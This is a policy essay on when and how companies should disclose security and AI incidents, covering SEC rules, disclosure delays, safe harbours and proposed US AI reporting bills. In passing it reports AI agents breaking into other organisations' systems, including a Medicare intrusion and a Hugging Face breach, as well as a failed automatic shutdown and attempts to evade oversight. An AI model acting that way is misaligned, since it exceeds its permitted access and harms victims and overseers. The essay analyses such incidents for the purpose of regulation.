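A public statement can help attackers if a company issues it while an intruder is still inside its systems, or if it describes a weakness that nobody has repaired. A confidential report to a regulator is much less likely to help them. Almost nobody has measured how often disclosure leads to further attacks, so the argument depends mostly on reasoning about who would read a statement and what they could do with it.

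Critics of early disclosure often run together four dangers, which arise from different details and end at different times.

| How disclosure could do harm | Who would benefit | The harmful detail | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It warns an intruder | Whoever is still inside the system | That the company has noticed, and how much it knows | When the company has shut the intruder out |
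| It reveals an unrepaired weakness | Other attackers | Where the weakness is and how it works | When the affected organisations have installed a repair |
| It strengthens an extortionist | A gang demanding money | The likely cost to the victim, or a missed legal deadline | Largely when the victim discloses, though the gang may still hold stolen data |
| It advertises a theft | Rival developers, foreign states and buyers | Which model the thief copied, and that the theft succeeded | Perhaps only when the model is obsolete |

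### What critics told the SEC

The fullest debate took place in 2022 and 2023, when the SEC was considering its four-day rule for material cybersecurity incidents. The SEC (2023) received more than 150 comment letters, some of which warned that a filing made during an attack would tip off the intruder. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that an intruder controls one of its servers, and its security team needs until Thursday to find all the compromised accounts and close them at once. If the company announces the incident on Tuesday, the intruder may copy whatever is still within reach and delete the evidence. An announcement on Friday, after the accounts are closed, would come too late to help the intruder.

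Commenters also worried that disclosure could alert attackers who had not yet heard of the weakness, particularly if many companies used the same supplier's faulty software. The draft rule would have required companies to say whether they had fixed the problem, and a company that answered no might have attracted more attacks.

Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, opposed even the narrower final rule. She argued that a filing would show the attacker when the company discovered the attack, what it knew and how much the attack was likely to cost, which would help the attacker estimate how large a ransom the company might pay. Later amendments would give the attacker regular updates, and other criminals would see that the company was distracted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* similarly argues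 for keeping an incident quiet until the company has contained it and closed off the way in.

The SEC accepted part of this argument. It no longer asked companies to state whether the incident was continuing, whether they had fixed it or whether anyone had taken data. But it refused to let them delay disclosure until they had contained the attack. It conceded that a filing alone might tip off an intruder and decided that investors' need for timely information justified the risk.

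In practice, the rule leaves some time to act. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the filing was due 17 days after discovery. That is enough time to shut out many intruders, but perhaps not a skilled one who has spent months creating hidden ways back in.

The argument that early disclosure tips off attackers is much weaker for control incidents, because a developer can usually stop its own misbehaving agent before publishing anything. Even in September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, someone stopped the run by hand within about three hours.

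### How good is the evidence?

There is little evidence that disclosing an incident leads to further attacks. The SEC said it could not quantify the effect, and the two studies it cited examined companies' warnings about cyber risk rather than their disclosures of incidents. One found no significant relationship between how specific a company's warnings were and whether it later suffered an incident. The other found that companies whose warnings described their security processes were less likely to later announce a breach than companies whose warnings were general.

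Both studies looked at general warnings in company reports, not announcements of particular attacks. Companies with good security may also find it easier to write specific warnings, which could hide any harm the detail caused. The SEC doubted that the results would apply to mandatory disclosure. Neither the SEC nor Peirce appears to have cited a study that followed companies after they announced a breach to see whether attackers came back. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would need to compare these companies with others that had kept their breaches secret.

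Researchers know more about what happens when technical details of a software flaw become public. In 2006, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang reported that attacks on a previously undisclosed flaw rose sharply when the vendor released a patch, then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers where to look, and many users are slow to install it. This supports keeping technical details private for a while, but it doesn't show that announcing a breach without those details attracts attackers.

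### The gang that reported its victim

The best-known case of criminals exploiting a disclosure rule happened before the rule took effect. According to Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023), the ransomware gang AlphV, or BlackCat, reportedly broke into the software company MeridianLink on 7 November 2023, copied data and demanded money. On 15 November, the gang published screenshots of a complaint it had made to the SEC about MeridianLink. SecurityWeek described this as apparently the first complaint of its kind.

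The ALPHV ransomware group complained to the SEC about its victim, MeridianLink, citing "a concerning issue regarding MeridianLink’s compliance" with the four-day disclosure rule, according to ITPro's *ALPHV ransomware group files SEC complaint against victim* (2023). Pinsent Masons' *Hackers blow regulatory whistle over data breach* (2023) reports that MeridianLink said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to its production platforms. The complaint had no legal basis because the rule did not apply until 18 December. Even if the rule had applied, the deadline would have run from a finding that the breach was material, not from the break-in.

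SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, from financial trade associations that want the disclosure rule abolished, argues that ransomware criminals have "weaponized" it. The MeridianLink case is one real example, but it is a poor argument for secrecy, because a gang can't threaten to reveal a breach that its victim has already announced. The gang can still threaten to publish the stolen data or model weights, but it could do that without any disclosure rule.

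Attackers could still use this tactic if the reports were confidential. AlphV complained to a regulator, and a gang could also report a company for missing a confidential deadline. The pressure this creates depends on the penalty. If thieves demanded $50 million for a developer's weights, a possible $1 million fine under state law would add little to their leverage. A European fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover might add a good deal, although the developer could remove either threat by filing on time.

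### Would news of one theft encourage another?

A frontier developer might fear that announcing the theft of its weights would show other attackers, including foreign intelligence services, that such a theft is possible and worth attempting. This is plausible, but no one has produced evidence for it. Foreign governments can learn that a leading model's weights are valuable without a company filing.

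Other attackers could learn more from the details of a theft than from the fact that it happened. If a developer names the model, confirms that the thief has a complete copy and admits that it doesn't know where the copy went, other states and criminals would learn that there may be a copy to buy, or to steal from the thief. Unlike the risk of tipping off an intruder, this danger continues after the developer secures its network, and it may last until newer models make the stolen one uninteresting. A developer could reasonably withhold some of these details from the public for longer than it withholds the fact of the theft.

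### Leaving out details and waiting

The SEC lets companies leave technical details out of their filings to avoid giving attackers a road map, as Gerding (2023) explained. This works fairly well when the danger is an unrepaired weakness. If an intruder is still in the company's systems, only delaying the filing helps, because even a filing without those details would reveal that the company has noticed.

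The US Attorney General can postpone a filing for national security or public safety, first for up to 30 days and then for up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. The SEC must agree to any further delay. In the stolen-weights example, the filing due on 18 March 2027 could therefore wait until 16 July, four and a half months after the discovery.

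At least two companies have announced that they got approval within four business days, which Peirce thought would be "quite a feat". AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the theft. F5, which makes equipment that directs network traffic, discovered in August 2025 that a state-backed intruder had stolen source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. With the department's approval, it waited until 15 October to disclose the theft and released fixes the same day. The department does not appear to publish a count of requests or refusals, so other companies may have received delays too.

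The F5 case is a good argument for a delay clause, because customers received the warning and the means to act on it at the same time. The benefit of delay is harder to see from outside in the AT&T case, where customers went nearly three months without knowing that somebody had their records.

Other American laws make it easier to delay disclosure. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, any law-enforcement official can postpone a breach notice by writing to the company and stating how long the delay should last. When the SEC adopted its rule, telephone companies that lost customer records had to tell the Secret Service and the FBI, then wait seven business days before telling anyone else. The financial associations call the SEC's exception complex and narrow and argue that it interferes with investigations. It is narrow, but investigations of hackers can last for years, and an exception for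 every open case could delay disclosure almost indefinitely.

### Giving the owner time to repair

Security researchers have long used coordinated (or responsible) vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's owner privately and publishes only after allowing time for a fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, plus up to 30 more for users to install a fix that arrives on time, but only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. A deadline protects users from an owner who would otherwise put off the fix.

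OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publishing a weakness. OpenAI tells the owner of the affected system privately and usually publishes only with the owner's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the weakness, the owner does not respond or the law requires it. The policy also sets no deadline for the first private message, which OpenAI took at least four weeks to send in the Medicare case. Under the policy, OpenAI prefers to use the owner's usual reporting channel, which may explain why it sent that message to a public tip-off address.

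Coordinated disclosure suits a control incident in which an agent has found a way into someone else's system. The developer can warn the owner at once and withhold the details from the public until the owner has fixed the system. Coordinated disclosure is less useful after someone steals a model's weights, because the developer cannot get them back by repairing its own network.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending coordinated disclosure from software flaws to dangerous abilities in AI models. Developers would report such abilities, such as a new model's skill at finding weaknesses in power-grid software, to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the report to agencies that could strengthen defences, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out.

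### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Something close to this happened in late 2026, though no law required it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they did not publish their methods.

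The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". This was not a breach, so there was no intruder to tip off and no victim to notify. Organisations can't fix the weaknesses with a software update. They have to replace the affected cryptography with newer standards, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations are likely to take longer, so a 90-day repair period would be far too short before publishing full technical details.

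Withholding those details therefore seems right, but the process still went badly. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the change. On the same day, officials said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The NSA did not name the affected systems (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the dire speculation that arose in the absence of this information, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Anthropic had confused matters by publishing separate research on 30 November about a different kind of cryptography. Bitcoin fell sharply, and a US official reassured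 people that they "don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*).

Uyeda (2023) warned that a premature announcement by one company could cause panic about others that used the same technology. December's events partly support this. However, officials offered reassurance from the first day, so the trouble came less from early disclosure than from saying too little about how serious the weaknesses were. A statement could have made this clear without explaining how to attack a system, by specifying whether the weaknesses merely impaired it or broke it completely. Even that would have given rivals a clue about where to look, and the companies may have judged the clue too valuable to give away.

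Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. A date would not obviously help an attacker, though it might show which model made the discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they told the government "promptly", but officials could if they received the dates in confidence.

Companies do not always need this much secrecy. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use. One was on a proposed signature scheme and the other was on a weakened version of a common cipher.

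### What secrecy costs other targets

If one company keeps quiet about an attack, others with the same weakness have no reason to look for it. The SEC counted warning other companies as a benefit of its rule, because those facing the same threat would have more time to limit the damage. The Hugging Face case provides some support for this. The victim's announcement probably helped OpenAI's investigators make the connection, and OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to check its models.

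These warnings were public, but confidential ones might have worked as well. Under the SEC's rule, a company may alert similar companies and the government as soon as it discovers an incident, before deciding whether the incident is material. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the forum reports that this has led to security improvements. But sharing is voluntary, and the pilot covered only the forum's six member companies. A hospital, a wiki moderator or a developer outside the forum would have to learn about an incident some other way.

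Most critics of the SEC rule object to telling the public about incidents, not to telling the government. Mayer Brown's *SEC rules making cyber disclosures public may raise risk* (2023) contrasts earlier regimes, in which companies usually told regulators privately first, with what one person quoted there calls "a disclose-to-everyone rule". The financial associations almost endorse confidential reports to regulators. They argue that these reports protect critical infrastructure and warn potential victims, and that public filings undermine them.

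The risk of tipping off an intruder is a good reason to delay or shorten some public statements, but a weak reason to delay a confidential report to a regulator, which the intruder normally won't see. An intruder who can read the company's email might see the report, so a company in that position should telephone the regulator or use a separate system.

### If someone steals the reports

Confidential reports are safe only while the office that holds them is secure. Foreign intelligence services would want to read a collection of reports from every frontier developer, because it would show which companies had struggled to contain their models, which weaknesses remained open and perhaps where stolen weights had gone.

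Hackers have broken into regulators' systems before. In 2016, hackers got into the SEC's filing system and read company results before publication, which allowed traders to make about $4 million. In January 2024, an intruder broke into a system where CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the assessments. CISA will also receive incident reports from critical infrastructure operators under CIRCIA.

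Intelligence agencies are a further problem because they may want to exploit a weakness rather than have it repaired. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had issued a repair a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted hospitals across England. Telling the government first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December, works well only if the government then helps defenders.

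None of this is a good argument against reporting to regulators, since the developer's own servers hold the same information and are also a target. But every extra copy adds to the risk, and a developer might have to report a single incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, whose officials may share the reports further. The American forms, at least, require so little detail that a stolen copy would be of little use. A regulator could send an inspector to read the most dangerous details, such as how to exploit an unrepaired weakness, at the developer's offices instead of keeping a copy. The developer would then have to preserve the records, because it might be tempted to alter or delete them before the inspector arrived.

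## Would reporting duties make companies look less hard for problems?

A badly designed reporting duty could make companies look less hard for problems. If the law punishes a developer for hiding an incident but not for failing to notice one, the developer can avoid punishment by not looking. Kolt and colleagues warn that an obligation to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Whether this happens depends on what the law penalises, how it treats companies that come forward, and how likely someone else is to find the incident.

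### A small model of the choice

Suppose that a developer's agent has broken into another firm's system and left traces only in the developer's logs. A review costing $5 million would find them. The developer has three options (all figures are invented):

- It does not look. There is a 20% chance that an outsider exposes the incident, which would cost the developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers.
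- It looks, repairs the fault and stays silent. The repair halves the chance of exposure to 10%.
- It looks and reports promptly. This costs $25 million in compensation and bad publicity, plus the $5 million review.

The table shows the expected cost of each option under different rules. The developer pays a fine only if somebody exposes the incident.

| Rules | Does not look | Looks and stays silent | Looks and reports | Cheapest option |
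|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $20m | $15m | $30m | Stay silent |
| $200m fine for hiding a known incident | $20m | $35m | $30m | Do not look |
| The same fine, plus a $100m fine for failing to monitor | $40m | $35m | $30m | Report |
| The $200m fine, plus legal protection that makes reporting $15m cheaper | $20m | $35m | $15m | Report |
| The $200m fine, with outsiders twice as likely to expose the incident | $40m | $65m | $30m | Report |

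In the second row, for instance, a developer that stays silent pays $5 million for the review and has a 10% chance of losing $300 million. The fine was meant to make the developer report, but it leads the developer to stop looking for problems. This is worse than having no law, because without the fine the developer would at least have repaired the fault.

A fine for failing to monitor solves this only in combination with the fine for hiding incidents. On its own, it would leave silence as the cheapest option, at $15 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a missed report is also too small. It would raise the cost of silence only from $15 million to $15.1 million, so the developer would behave as if there were no duty to report. A European fine could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to change the result.

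The model leaves out other reasons companies have to look for problems. Unreliable agents are hard to sell, and many of their developers care about safety. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of old runs, and Anthropic searched its own tests after reading about Hugging Face. Companies evidently look for problems without a strict reporting law, but these cases are weak evidence of what they would do if every discovery could lead to a large fine.

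### Deadlines that start at discovery

If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, it never starts for a company that discovers nothing. Some companies in Lin and She's study seem to have gained time by giving false discovery dates, and not looking for problems is a safer way to do the same. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois makes warnings harder to ignore than California's "discovery" standard does, but it doesn't require companies to look for them.

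Duties to report safety assessments can create the same problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what a risk assessment reveals, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. The state laws have this weakness because they require summaries of "any" assessment of risk from internal use. California's mandatory safety frameworks make skipping somewhat harder, but each developer decides how demanding its own framework is.

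Companies in other industries have exploited gaps in reporting rules. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. When an American regulator was unclear about which safety documents it required, carmakers gave misleading answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled its cars for those defects. However, these companies were hiding problems they knew about, and it is harder to study companies that avoid looking for problems because they leave little evidence.

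One remedy is to start the reporting period when the company *should* have known about an incident. The health-privacy law HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that anyone in the workforce knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, what OpenAI's staff saw in May could have started the reporting period, although it would still be debatable whether it was a reportable event.

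It is hard to define reasonable diligence for a company that runs billions of agent tasks. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard monitoring requirements for AI and no widely used system for spotting near misses. They add that more sensitive monitors raise more alerts, which people have to check. Staff would have seen the alert that mattered among thousands of others, whereas a judge looking back would already know which one it was.

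A "should have known" rule would therefore work better if the law also set a minimum standard of monitoring, such as automated monitors on every run in which an agent can use tools, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes, but their guidance is voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues caution that logging what users do raises privacy concerns. Those concerns are weaker for training and test runs that involve no customers, and those runs produced most of the known incidents of 2026.

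Outside auditors could test a developer's monitoring by staging harmless breaches in a closed test environment and recording how many the developer notices and how quickly. This would be more informative than counting reports, because a developer that reports nothing may have either well-behaved agents or poor monitors.

### Victims and whistleblowers

The last row of the model shows that a higher chance of exposure can have the same effect as a second fine. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers, but never from official reporting systems.

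California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but victims often cannot tell whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, could not at first. GovAI wants agents to be easier to trace to their developers. Tracing would not reveal incidents that stay inside a company, which only an employee or a resident auditor is likely to notice.

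Research suggests that employees are a valuable source of information about corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. The study could not include frauds that nobody exposed, but it supports the idea that rewards encourage insiders to report fraud.

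California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), the San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The law's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices strange traffic might not qualify, and most contractors would not. These workers can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many worrying test results involve nothing illegal.

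### When a report becomes evidence

An honest incident report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer warns that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The state AI laws exempt reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff may still be able to ask a court to order the developer to produce its copy. American evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but most courts have not extended that protection to the investigation that explained why the repair was needed.

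Companies can try to rely on legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with their lawyers and, usually, documents prepared because they expect a lawsuit. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and companies can lose it. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, customers sued and asked for a report that the bank's lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand it over because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

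Rulings like this give companies a reason to write less down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites research by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods on how firms may deliberately document less if they fear that plaintiffs will use the records. A reporting duty is of little use if the company has avoided writing an analysis of the incident's cause.

Criminal law gives executives a reason to report what they already know. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole data on 57 million people. He was convicted for the cover-up, not for weak security. But fear of prosecution for concealment doesn't give executives a reason to look for problems they don't yet know about.

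### How aviation protects people who report

A safe harbour protects those who report promptly and candidly from some penalties, or from some uses of the report. The main precedent grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

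The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, then handed it to NASA, which found it easier to win pilots' trust because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes a report its author filed after briefly flying into restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction. Nobody was hurt, but other pilots could easily make the same mistake.

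The FAA generally cannot use these reports to punish people, and it waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers in some other way if the pilot meets several conditions:

- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
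- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The immunity is limited. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, and according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, it has revealed hazards that no other source did. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. An American railway version, also run by NASA, had attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies by 2022, and some members later left because they thought it was ineffective.

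The reporting system pilots use would be difficult to copy for frontier AI developers. There are so few developers that removing a name may not hide who filed a report. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers could guess a developer's identity from the tests it describes. AI engineers also have no licence to lose, so they probably fear their employer more than the regulator, and immunity from official penalties would not stop an employer from dismissing them.

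Safe harbours for companies are a closer match. America's environmental regulator, the EPA, waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The EPA excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that companies that reported themselves to the EPA later improved their compliance. Companies that volunteer may already be more committed to complying, but the scheme does not seem to have attracted mainly firms trying to avoid penalties.

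### What immunity can hide

The FAA has a similar scheme for airlines, but in one case the regulator had become too accommodating to act on a report. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The scheme required the airline to stop the violation at once, but an FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying for several more days. Inspectors later found cracks in six of them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

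Critics of immunity fear this kind of relationship, and a regulator that oversees only a few powerful AI companies would be particularly prone to it. Immunity can also be unfair to victims. If an agent destroys a small firm's records, the firm should still be able to claim compensation, even if the developer reported the incident promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds that few reporting systems manage to serve both learning and accountability, and suggests that governments may need a separate system for each.

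A middle position, which Congress chose for CIRCIA, is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. When the law's reporting rules take effect, plaintiffs will not be able to use a company's report, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence. They will still be able to obtain the original logs and question the engineers. Filing a report would therefore not make the company's position in court much worse, and the company could not hide an old email by attaching it to the report.

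Compulsory reporting can also be combined with lenient treatment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which cover both compulsory and voluntary reports and remove names from them. The rules also establish a "just culture", which generally protects people who report honest mistakes. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The paper suggests a similar approach for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act.

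Protecting the report seems a better starting point for AI than immunity from fines. The American state laws fine developers for failing to report an incident or for breaking their own safety frameworks, not for the incident itself, so waiving fines would often help them little. In the model, most of the cost of reporting comes from lawsuits and publicity. Protecting the report would reduce that cost somewhat, though perhaps by less than the $15 million in the table, because plaintiffs could still use the logs.

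Near misses deserve more lenient treatment than harmful incidents because there is no victim to compensate. They are also far more common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. These incentives may well produce more reports. In a survey of health-care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports, although survey answers are weaker evidence than changes in behaviour. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours in a pilot first, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

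### Can regulators use what they receive?

No regulator appears to have published what it has received under the new AI laws. The first summary from Cal OES is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's official list of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York and Illinois have nothing to publish yet, and the European Commission does not have to publish what it receives.

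Cal OES mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and it has been slow to publish the lessons from them. The office itself counted 23 unfinished reviews of past emergencies, some dating back to 2017, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. LAist reports that the office released its review of the 2018 Camp Fire ten months after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires started. Cal OES replied that it was streamlining the process while keeping its standards rigorous. A disaster review involves many agencies and takes much more work than an annual summary of AI incidents, so the delays are only indirect evidence. They are still a poor sign, because the office will have to learn from incidents in a field that changes every few months.

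*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, says that California still has to decide how to triage incident information and make sure that companies report enough of it. One of the study's contributors has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI, a small illustration of the competition for staff.

Other governments are in a similar position to California. Qiao and colleagues surveyed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Arnold and Llerena doubt that American states have the resources or expertise to deal with national security risks, and favor relying partly on outside auditors.

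An office that oversees a handful of frontier developers could manage with a small staff, provided that some of them can read an agent's logs and tell when an explanation does not match them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that administering and reviewing CIRCIA reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years, but that law will cover roughly 300,000 organisations.

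An office without that skill could weaken the incentive to look. If companies never hear back, their engineers may start to treat reports as paperwork and put less effort into them, as apparently happened at some of the railway companies. *Safe for Whom?* argues that confidential AI reports will earn trust only if they lead to public lessons. The regulator could start by telling every developer which fault to check for, without naming the source.

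## What would a workable timetable look like?

A workable timetable would need several deadlines. It might require a telephone call within hours while the danger is still growing, a direct warning to anyone affected, a short written notice within three days, and a public account later. The main American proposals each include only some of these steps.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, or GAAIA, in June. It would have given frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Reports would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, and each violation would have carried a $1 million penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

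On 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which cut the deadline to 72 hours. Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* records.

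| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent | A shorter period, which the Secretary would set |
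| Recipient of ordinary reports | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| First report | The date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | A detailed description, with the discovery date and suspected cause if known |
| Later updates | Optional | Compulsory |
| Near misses | Not covered | Covered if only luck prevented serious harm |
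| Maximum penalty | $1 million per day | $2 million per day |

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and it was still pending in September. Kelley's (2026) *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models. Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. In the Senate, Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

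The FRONTIER Act improves on the state laws mainly in what it counts as an incident. Under the state laws, stolen weights and loss of control usually count only if somebody dies or is injured. The federal bill drops that condition, so a developer would have to report a theft even if nobody had yet used the stolen model. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify as loss of control. But the bill does not define that term, so it could arguably also cover an agent that opens one forbidden web page. Congress could borrow the definition in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which limits the term to significant actions that nobody instructed.

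Moran's bill is more specific. It covers attempts to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, so it would clearly include the Medicare intrusion. It also covers attempts to steal weights that had a credible chance of success. Less sensibly, it applies the same seven-day limit to dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up AI research. Staff may notice such a capability gradually over weeks of testing, which makes it hard to say when the seven days begin. A regular risk summary seems a better place to report these capabilities.

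The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit starts when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but its 24-hour limit for emergencies starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. If a company took three days to confirm an incident, its emergency notice could be due a day after its ordinary report. Starting both limits from reasonable belief would solve this.

Daily penalties make lateness expensive. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August and emailed Australia on 10 September. If the incident had qualified under both bills and OpenAI had reported it to the Commerce Department that day, the report would have been 26 days late under the FRONTIER Act, with a maximum fine of $26 million, and 22 days late under Moran's bill, with a maximum of $44 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

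Neither bill requires the developer to warn the victim, such as a hospital whose systems an agent has broken into. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours after receiving an urgent report to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, including the Speaker of the House.

### What happens after the first report

The proposals from outside Congress focus more on what reports contain and how they are used than on deadlines. None of GovAI's seven recommendations sets a deadline. They would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use, make agents easier to trace, and pilot safe harbours for candid reports. They would also specify which data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and have regulators check that developers had fixed the fault and shared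 the lessons. GovAI notes that European rules don't require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice at first and expect a thorough report once the developer has resolved the event, or earlier if officials ask. For less urgent matters they favour periodic reports, which would spare companies from rushing an assessment just before a product launch. They would also let the government pass warnings to vulnerable companies. However, a company could put off the full report by keeping the incident open, as it could under the European code, so the report also needs a final date.

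Under Ortega's national-security regime, after a developer's 24-hour notice that an event had weakened its safety argument, an agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to make improvements. These powers would be valuable after an incident that exposed a shared fault, but the agency would need far more technical staff than an office that only collects forms.

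The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an information-sharing group can trigger a reporting duty. Suppose a developer describes odd agent behaviour to its rivals, and one of them replies that the same behaviour led to a breach. That reply could give the developer a reasonable belief and start its 72-hour deadline. The law could make clear that the conversation itself is not reportable, but still require a report if the developer then finds a breach.

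### How nuclear plants do it

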